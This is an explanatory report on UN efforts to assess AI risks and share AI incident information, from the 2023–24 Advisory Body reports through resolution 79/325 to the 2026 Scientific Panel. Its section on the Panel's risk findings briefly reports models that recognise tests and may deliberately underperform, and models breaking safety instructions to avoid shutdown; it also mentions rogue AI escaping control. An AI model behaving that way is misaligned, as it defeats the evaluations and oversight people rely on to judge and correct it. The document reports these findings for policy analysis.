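# United Nations proposals for sharing AI risk information and assessing AI scientifically

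## What the UN advisory body proposed, 2023 to 2024

Since 2023, United Nations bodies have proposed two ways of keeping every government informed about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI): a scientific report shared by all countries, and a forum where they discuss the risks and, in some versions, tell one another when something has gone wrong. The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a committee of 39 experts, developed both proposals. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024.

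Governments decide on such proposals in the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, a few kinds of question, including the budget, need a two-thirds majority and the rest need a simple majority. States usually negotiate a text in advance and adopt it without voting. No state has a veto, unlike in the Security Council, as Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) notes. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, though UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, describes them as reflecting "the weight of world opinion". The Assembly can therefore create a panel or convene a meeting, but it cannot order a government or a company to hand over a document.

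An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system did harm or could have done so. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses narrower terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which calls actual harms "incidents" and potential dangers "hazards". The 2024 definition, reproduced on the website beSpacific, covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system led to the harm directly or indirectly. The OECD followed this with *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). Near misses also matter for preventing accidents, so the wider sense of "incident" is more useful for that purpose.

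People often use "sharing information about AI risk" to mean both scientific assessment and incident sharing, but a body could do the first very well and contribute nothing to the second. In a scientific assessment, experts read the existing research, most of which is already public, and write down where it agrees, where it conflicts and where it is missing. In incident sharing, a company or government reports an incident to other governments. These reports are usually private, often embarrassing and sometimes dangerous to publish, for example when they describe a working method for getting a model to help with an attack. Sharing them requires a channel, a rule about what counts as an incident, some promise of confidentiality and a reason for the holder to come forward.

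### The climate panel as a model

The best-known scientific assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. According to the IPCC (2024), hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research, and the IPCC does none of its own. Thousands more scientists review the drafts over several rounds, and the authors use a fixed vocabulary to state how certain each finding is. They may discuss the effects of different policies, but they do not tell governments which to choose. Governments then use the reports as a basis for negotiations at the UN climate conferences.

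The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is made up of governments. Representatives of its 195 member states meet in plenary to make the major decisions and elect the bureau that guides the scientific work. The Advisory Body instead proposed an AI panel of experts serving in a personal capacity. Such a panel would start sooner and involve less diplomatic haggling, but no government would have endorsed its findings.

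The idea of an IPCC for AI was several years old by then. France and Canada had envisaged one in 2018, in an initiative that became the Global Partnership on AI, and the literature review *International AI Institutions* collects a number of later versions. In one of them, from 2023, Mulgan and colleagues combined scientific assessment and information sharing in a single observatory, which would publish an annual report and keep a standardised global database of incidents. The review also covers objections. Roberts observed that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before the IPCC, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks than about the climate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues pointed out that climate researchers have plenty of data, while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get access to it. The lack of access seems to me harder to solve through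 better organisation, because an assessment of published work can be no better than what companies allow to be published.

### The interim report and its seven functions

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business, universities and civil society, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. The terms of reference, printed in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023), provided for nominations by member states, a public call for candidates, and a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers, and both reports include a notice that they represent a majority consensus and that no member has to endorse every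 point. The terms of reference also allowed for a second report with detailed recommendations on "a new international agency for the governance of artificial intelligence".

The interim report came out in under two months. Its authors declined to propose an institution and listed seven functions that some institution, or a network of them, ought to perform. They arranged these by "hardness", from studying AI at the soft end to enforcing rules at the hard end, and estimated how long each component would take to set up. Matching the components to the functions gives this picture:

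| Function | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make different jurisdictions' rules work together, under a framework endorsed at the UN | 6–24 months |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI across borders, for example through liability rules and shared testing | 12–24 months |
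| 5. Pool talent, computing power and data for the UN's development goals | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | More than 36 months |
| 7. Secure compliance and accountability, based on norms | 24 to more than 36 months |

Function 1 was an IPCC-style assessment of AI, with a report about every six months. It included "arrangements with companies on access to information", which would have partly addressed the objection about data.

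Incident sharing enters the UN's plans in Function 6, which the Advisory Body justified with the gravest dangers in the document. It warned that AI models could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, that AI-enabled cyber tools could make attacks on critical infrastructure more likely, and that a rogue AI escaping control could not be ruled out. It therefore saw a need for a global capacity to monitor, report and respond rapidly to "systemic vulnerabilities and disruptions to international stability". One model was the "macro-prudential" framework of central banking, which protects the financial system as a whole. The AI version would bring together frameworks that countries had developed at home. For reporting, the members looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where states reassure each other about nuclear safety and security, and to the World Health Organization's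 disease surveillance.

The three paragraphs on function 6 leave open who would report, to whom, how quickly, and whether reporting would be mandatory. The accompanying table lists "information sharing mechanisms that respect commercial and national security information" under "enforcement", beside liability schemes and dispute settlement. It lists emergency response separately, with "off-switches" among the measures. This grouping mattered later. Governments can exchange incident reports voluntarily, without a treaty or inspectors, but the interim report placed information exchange among measures that need both.

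### The final report: a panel and a dialogue

The members then received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 "deep dives" with over 500 experts. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) records that respondents thought states would have to take on treaty obligations before the hard functions, including reporting, were possible, and that the case for such functions "was not yet made". The final report therefore makes seven recommendations for softer functions.

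In Recommendation 1, the Advisory Body proposed an independent international scientific panel. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree and where more research is needed. It would also publish a quarterly digest on an area where AI could help achieve the development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and serious gaps in governance. The supporting chapter outlines a panel of 30 to 50 members, with a first term of three to five years and a steering committee to set the research agenda. The Advisory Body cited the IPCC as one precedent but warned against copying any precedent directly.

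The panel would not necessarily do its own research, but it would benefit from the UN as a "safe harbour" where researchers could exchange ideas on the state of the art, including people from countries and companies that might not otherwise talk. In law, a safe harbour usually shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The chapter proposes no such protection and no confidentiality rule, so a company scientist who brought the panel a worrying unpublished result would be no better protected than at an ordinary conference. The panel's mandate also does not repeat the interim report's call for arrangements with companies on access to information.

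Recommendation 2 is for a policy dialogue among governments and other participants, held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Its purposes are to share good practice, build common understandings of how to carry out AI governance, and discuss the panel's reports. Under item 2(c), participants would also voluntarily share information about significant incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". This incident sharing is the part of function 6 that remained.

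The threshold in 2(c) is high and rather odd, because it covers an event only after some state's agencies have struggled with it. It excludes near misses, as well as a laboratory's discovery that its model can do something dangerous, because no agency has yet had to respond. The threshold also depends on which country is affected. A cyberattack that a rich country easily contains would not qualify there, even though a country with a small cybersecurity agency might need a warning about it. Meeting every six months also suits studying past cases better than issuing urgent warnings.

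The full chapter adds little to the summary on procedure. The Advisory Body cited the need to detect and respond to incidents across jurisdictions as one reason for working at the global level. But its operational plan for the dialogue has no reporting form, contact points or confidentiality rule, and it lists "thresholds for tracking and reporting of AI incidents" as a possible workshop topic. Elsewhere in the report, the members wrote that the dialogue could become a forum for incidents "over time" and repeated their 2023 comparison with the IAEA and disease surveillance.

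The other five recommendations are an exchange for AI standards, a network of centres to build countries' AI skills, a global fund for AI, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

### Why no agency

The Advisory Body described incident reporting most fully in a section titled "An international AI agency?", about an institution it chose not to recommend. Such an agency could monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security. It could also receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, report on serious breaches, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. By contrast, 2(c) gives nobody the job of receiving reports and checking whether they are true.

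The members gave political and practical reasons for not proposing an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Their consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for one, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They wanted proposals that could realistically succeed within a year. They also thought the usual comparison with the IAEA was weak. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas AI weapons will probably be cheap and easy to hide.

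The members left open the possibility of a stronger body. Possible triggers include the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The members conceded that waiting for the threat to emerge may leave too little time to respond, and proposed a "watching brief" by experts as a first step. But the panel would have to spot the triggers largely from published research, while early evidence of an uncontrollable system would probably be held inside a company.

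### The 118 countries

To support its case for a universal forum, the Advisory Body counted how many of the 193 UN members were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 group of large economies (both 2019), a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). Seven countries were party to all of them, 68 to some and 118 to none.

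The 118 countries include 48 of the 54 states in Africa, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the UN's Western group, which also includes countries such as Australia and Türkiye.

The number of states that belong to all seven initiatives means little. The sample includes a G7 statement, so only G7 members could belong to all seven, and all seven G7 members do. The count of 118 states that belong to none does not have this problem, because every G7 member also belongs to other initiatives in the sample and dropping the statement would leave the count unchanged.

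Other choices affect the count. The sample leaves out regional work, such as that of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a state does not count as involved merely because the European or African Union took part on its behalf. It also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and any initiative led by China. As the Advisory Body acknowledged in a note, the seven initiatives are not all comparable, since some came from standing organisations and others from ad hoc invitations. Several let states join later, so a state's absence does not necessarily mean it was excluded. Finally, the count is of states rather than people, and the 118 do not include China, India, Brazil or Indonesia, because all four belong to the G20.

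The figure of 118 countries supports the claim that, in mid-2024, the main cross-regional groupings left out most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It does not show that those 118 countries had no say in AI governance anywhere. The count excludes the UN's own texts, which is fair when the aim is to establish what exists outside the UN. Whether a forum of all states would do the work better is a separate dispute, which became acute in 2026. The count is even weaker evidence about incident sharing, because signing the Bletchley Declaration or the G20 principles does not entitle a government to anyone's incident reports.

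### An early critic

In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (February 2024), the law professor David Kaye welcomed the attention to countries outside the centres of AI development but found the remedies vague. The body's members identified a concentration of power in a few companies and states but never mentioned competition policy. They called for "interoperable" rules without explaining why a country should align its law with its neighbour's, or who besides multinational companies would benefit. They based their principles on human rights law without naming the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Kaye also found little on AI's environmental impact and no clear role for civil society. He wanted civil society groups to be accredited in any new forum and able to chair its bodies. He listed Function 6 without comment.

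The final report addressed some of Kaye's criticisms. It names the human rights office as a possible source of staff for the AI office and as a contributor to the dialogue, though this is well short of the central role he had urged. It also includes the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, whose earlier omission he had noted. The members now gave reasons for interoperability, saying that common ground would prevent a race to the bottom between regulators, reduce friction across borders and help with incidents that span several jurisdictions. They also conceded part of his argument for diversity by granting that global governance of every aspect of AI would be "impossible and undesirable".

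The report suggests competition law as a possible workshop topic, while noting that it remains a matter for national and regional authorities. It lists energy use and other environmental harms among the risks, but none of its seven recommendations deals with them. It sets aside part of each dialogue session for civil society and technology companies to offer expertise and views, but gives civil society no right to chair anything.

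## How governments turned the proposals into a mandate, 2024 to 2025

Governments committed to the Advisory Body's first two recommendations in the month it published them. On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote, along with its annex on digital matters, the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, governments agreed to create two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is "to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is to involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", a UN phrase that includes companies, researchers and civil society.

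Neither clause mentions incidents. Recommendation 2(c), under which governments would have voluntarily told one another about serious AI incidents, was therefore dropped before anyone began writing detailed rules.

The Compact left those rules, including who would choose the experts and who would pay, to a further negotiation. In November 2024 the Assembly's president appointed two ambassadors to facilitate it, Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co facilitators in the consultations* (2025). They held their first consultation on 17 January 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) then lists a paper of "elements" in February, a first or "zero" draft in March and four revisions between May and July.

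### From early warnings to existing research

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set out the main ideas the ambassadors had collected from the consultations. At that stage, the proposed Panel would do horizon scanning, offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacities.

The zero draft no longer included the early warnings, but it still provided for "timely and adaptive outputs" and for assessments of AI's capabilities as well as its risks. The first revision, summarised in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), narrowed the Panel's task to synthesising and analysing existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) had lobbied for such a limit, asking for a clear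 statement that the Panel "does not conduct new research" and proposing that it collate material from bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes. But the drafters may simply have gone back to the Compact, whose clause on the Panel also leaves out capabilities.

The method of choosing the experts changed with almost every draft. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. Seven civil society organisations and three individuals objected to the second group in Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), warning that it might "mediate or neutralise" the findings. The ambassadors replaced both groups with a single panel of 40 and proposed that an independent committee appoint it. Governments would elect half of that committee through a new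 "Plenary on AI", and the Secretary-General would name the other half. Three weeks later, the second revision dropped both the committee and the plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would put a list of 40 names to the Assembly.

*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, called the second revision "a clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments and other participants less of a role in the Dialogue. The paper also reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, would not support the draft. The coalition wanted governments to come first in AI governance and developing countries to get more help with their own AI laws and policies. A week later, the third revision expanded the passages on building capacity and added open-source software and open AI models as topics for the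 Dialogue.

On 17 July the ambassadors circulated the fourth revision as the "final draft". In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Under this "silence procedure", a text is accepted if no government objects. At least one presumably did, because the Assembly adopted a different text more than five weeks later.

According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the most significant change was to the dialogue's intended outcome. The third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the fourth for a negotiated declaration. The final version only has governments consult one another to reach "common understandings".

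The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' meeting summary, quotes Iraq's delegate as saying, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, that the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, although that same morning it demanded one on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text.

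### The exclusion of military AI

The limit to civilian AI goes back to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Its second draft set out goals for the digital future in general, and negotiators added the words "in the non-military domain" in the third draft (2024).

The exclusion of military AI became firmer with each revision during 2025. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, it appears only in a description of the Compact. The third revision applied it to the resolution itself, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The fourth extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the adopted text kept this wording. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the exclusion among the main additions of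 June, but neither it nor the drafts name the governments that asked for the change.

The United Nations Advisory Body had suggested bringing UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, into the dialogue's discussion of risks to cover the regulation of military AI systems. Resolution 79/325 rules that out. Governments had already taken up military AI separately in December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, number 79/239, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

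The resolution does not define the non-military domain, so it is unclear what else the non-military limit rules out. Global Partners Digital feared that it would exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The Panel can presumably still assess a chatbot that helps a private individual plan an attack, but it is much less clear whether it can assess a commercial image-recognition model that an army has adapted for targeting.

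### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which gives the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. The selection must take account of expertise, geography, gender and countries' levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The nationality rule matters most for the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies but can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them.

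Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so if appointed. Article 19 and its co-signatories had asked for this continuing duty. In the second revision, the Assembly still only "encourages" disclosure. Disclosure is the only safeguard, as the resolution does not bar company employees or require members with a stake in a question to stay out of the drafting.

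Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended a stricter design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They would have closed the central expert committee to anyone with current ties to industry or government, and put companies on an advisory council that met the experts at least three times a year. They reasoned that people in industry know the most about AI's capabilities and risks, and might share more of what they know if asked regularly. The council would still have depended on companies' goodwill, but it would have given the Panel regular opportunities to ask for information.

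The resolution creates no such council and gives the Panel no right to obtain data from companies or states. The Panel may set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts", but it cannot compel a company to discuss an unpublished test result. The Advisory Body had justified a scientific panel partly as a way to narrow the knowledge gap between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else. A panel that works from existing research can usefully narrow the gap between governments that follow the literature and those that cannot afford to, but it does not reduce the companies' lead over either group.

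Each year the Panel issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report. As on the climate panel, the experts may point out, for instance, that a common safety test misses certain failures, but may not tell governments to require a better one. The mandate provides for one annual report "including" "thematic briefs", so it is uncertain whether the Panel could publish a brief on its own in February if something alarming emerged in January. The Panel's co-chairs can at least raise new matters in the Assembly, where they give updates up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Governments have no vote on the findings, whereas Morse and colleagues proposed letting a council of 40 states amend the report by a two-thirds majority.

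The Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York. It has a plenary open to all kinds of participants, which includes a segment for senior government figures. The Panel's report is also presented, and there are discussions on seven themes, which range from safe and trustworthy systems to human rights and open models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, so governments do not have to agree on a text.

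| | Advisory Body, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, and ad hoc reports on new risks | One annual report, including thematic briefs |
| Meetings | Twice a year, one more on opportunities and one more on risks | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Incident sharing | Voluntary, for significant incidents that strained state agencies | None |
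| Secretariat | New AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | Support from existing UN bodies |
| Money | Existing UN resources first for the office; a separate global fund to widen access to AI | Existing resources and voluntary donations |

Incident sharing was left out from the start rather than cut in late bargaining. It is absent from the elements paper, the operative paragraphs of the zero draft, and the second, third and fourth revisions, and CADE's detailed summary of the first revision does not list it either. The Dialogue instead includes the sharing of "best practices and lessons learned". A government could describe an incident under that heading, but it would do so in front of companies, campaigners and rival states, in a forum that the Assembly set up for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions", and probably months after the event. Nobody has the task of collecting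 reports between meetings.

The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so neither gets a new budget. States, companies, foundations and other donors may make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* (2025) points out that the UN was cutting its workforce, and that its small digital technology office, which is central to running both bodies, already relied heavily on donations. The brief calls for clear rules on vetting donors. The resolution contains no such rules, so an AI company could help fund the body that assesses its products as long as the contribution is disclosed. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* adds that Panel members are unpaid, which may put off the experts from poorer countries whom the Panel most needs for balance.

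### Review after the second Dialogue

The resolution schedules a launch meeting in New York in September 2025, followed by two Dialogues. The first is to take place in Geneva in 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The second is to take place in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting then also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", drawing on the summaries of the Dialogues and on contributions from others. The result goes into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. This is the only point at which the process could produce something governments have agreed on together, though they don't have to agree on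 anything. Incident sharing could come back as a priority area if enough of them wanted it.

At the same review, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. In the zero draft and the second revision, both bodies "shall be reviewed". From the third revision on, the text explicitly provides for a decision on continuation but makes it optional.

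The resolution is better read as continuing the Dialogue every year unless the Assembly ends or changes it. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually", alternating between two cities, and set no expiry date. It also wrote that the Dialogue will "initially" meet at the 2026 and 2027 events, which suggests that later meetings will follow. The mandate could instead be read as allowing only one more meeting after Geneva, because no date or place is fixed beyond 2027 and a decision on "continuation" suggests that the mandate might otherwise lapse. Even if the mandate continues, a 2028 meeting would still need a host conference and money.

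Members who join the Panel in 2026 will serve into 2029, so governments may decide at the review whether to keep the Panel while its first members are midway through their term.

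## The Panel's members, first report and critics, 2026

### Choosing the experts

Secretary-General António Guterres invited applications for the Panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel. Guterres recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most the resolution allows.

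Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies Joëlle Barral as a senior research director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

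The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote but voted on its members. On 12 February 2026 the United States, which considered the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote on the proposed members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

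Ukraine supported the Panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, alleging close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The only Russian on the Panel is Andrei Neznamov. Delegates voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one expert without rejecting the other 39. The Panel's first report did not include members' conflict-of-interest declarations, so outsiders could not use them to check Ukraine's allegations.

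At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio of Canada is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and now helps run LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. The United Kingdom had already asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

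### A report in three months

The members had little time before the first Dialogue, which was due to open on 6 July. They met once in person, for a three-day plenary, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. At the United Nations launch briefing, Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using data through May. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

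The report shows signs of haste. Its summary compares jobs in 2018 with jobs in 1945, but the chapter on the economy starts the same comparison in 1940 and applies it only to the United States. More seriously, the members describe no outside review of the draft like the climate panel's, and they present wider consultation with experts as a later step.

The members call the report a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point, but Ressa described it at the launch as "the minimum we all agree on". If she is right, even the most sceptical members accepted the warnings, which gives them extra weight. The written disclaimer, however, allows for several members to disagree with any particular warning without readers knowing.

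### What the Panel found on risk

The Panel's main idea about risk is the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology changes so quickly that the evidence may come too late to act on.

AI is hard to assess partly because test scores can be misleading. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. The leading models now score almost perfectly on many tests, so those tests no longer show which model is better. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. They could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, whether or not they were told to.

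The members wrote that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to reach a goal, will follow their instructions. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The support for these statements is uneven. The Panel cites only one paper for the lack of reliable control methods, *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from 2015 that predates today's language models. The claim may well be true, and it is hard to cite proof that a method does not exist. But a government adviser who follows the reference will not learn what developers have tried since.

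The third finding is the most relevant to information sharing. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for holding a model back. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

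The Panel's account of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, illustrates the problem, because it relied on publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In spring 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, and with the help of such models it fixed 423 in April 2026. Attackers could use the same ability, so developers gave only selected organisations access to the models. The Panel's account gave governments a useful summary of the danger, but no information that the companies had not already released.

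The report's figures on AI progress also date from spring 2026. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best models correctly answered about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the top score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures show how fast scores were rising but not what AI can do now.

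The Panel also had to interpret the exclusion of military AI. It left out autonomous weapons, along with chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". It did consider misuse by people not acting for a state, and found that AI is lowering the expertise they need to make biological agents, but that researchers still poorly understand the extent of the risk.

### Incidents and talks with developers

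The Panel treated incident reporting mainly as a way to measure how AI behaves after release, alongside usage data from developers and accounts from users. It noted that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases. The members wrote that expanding such databases follows the practice of other industries where failures have grave consequences.

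They did not propose a UN database or a channel for governments to warn each other. They came closest on cybersecurity, suggesting that public and private bodies expand their arrangements for sharing threat intelligence and newly discovered flaws. They also wanted reporting rules to establish who had operational control of an AI agent, because agents can cause harm without any identifiable person overseeing them.

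The Panel was more definite about meetings, calling platforms for structured dialogue between leading developers, governments and scientists "critical". Such talks already take place at AI summits, in standards bodies, among national AI safety institutes and in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the members found each venue partial and ad hoc. They described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks open to every country, which would complement the existing venues. They did not say whether companies could speak there in confidence.

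This comes close to a recommendation, though the Panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the members had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not their role and would politicise their work, making it harder to provide the evidence. Yet in the report the members favour a fairly specific set of measures, including independent testing and more talks with developers. A government that dislikes those measures could reasonably call the report prescriptive in places.

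### The other report that Bengio chairs

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers much of the same research. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit mandated the series, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February.

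| | The Panel's preliminary report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | UN General Assembly | Countries at the Bletchley summit; the UK commissioned the chair |
| Role of governments | The Assembly appoints the 40 authors from the Secretary-General's list | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate one adviser |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
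| Control of the text | The Panel | The chair and the independent experts |

Twenty-nine countries supported the 2026 edition by each sending an adviser. This did not amount to endorsing its findings, over which the experts had full discretion.

The two reports overlap a good deal on the dangers of general-purpose AI. Bengio and three other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, helped write the safety report, as did Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel also cites the safety report as its source for the evidence dilemma and the point about developers' goodwill. The two reports are hardly isolated from each other, although *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future*, an essay Tech Policy Press published on the day of the launch, describes assessments of this kind as moving largely in isolation. The Panel adds most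 on matters beyond the safety of general-purpose models, such as specialised tools for farming and medical screening.

The United Nations responds to concerns about duplication by saying that the Panel fills a gap no existing body addresses, and that it delivers ongoing assessments where others produce one-off reports. Ongoing assessment does not set the Panel apart from the safety report, which had an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The stronger argument is political, because every UN member could vote on the Panel's membership and can question its findings at the Dialogue. For a government with no adviser on the safety report, that may justify some duplication.

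Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls the Panel redundant for a different reason, saying that UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the same ground. The Panel replies that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI.

### Disputes over independence and money

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the Panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. The Panel's report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind, and it includes no declarations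 of members' interests.

Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence of capture. They pointed out that other scientific bodies do more to manage conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database, and the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential disclosures. They called on the AI Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules for when members must step aside. They also asked governments and the UN to pool donations and to separate the Panel's scientific work from the UN digital office that coordinates its secretariat.

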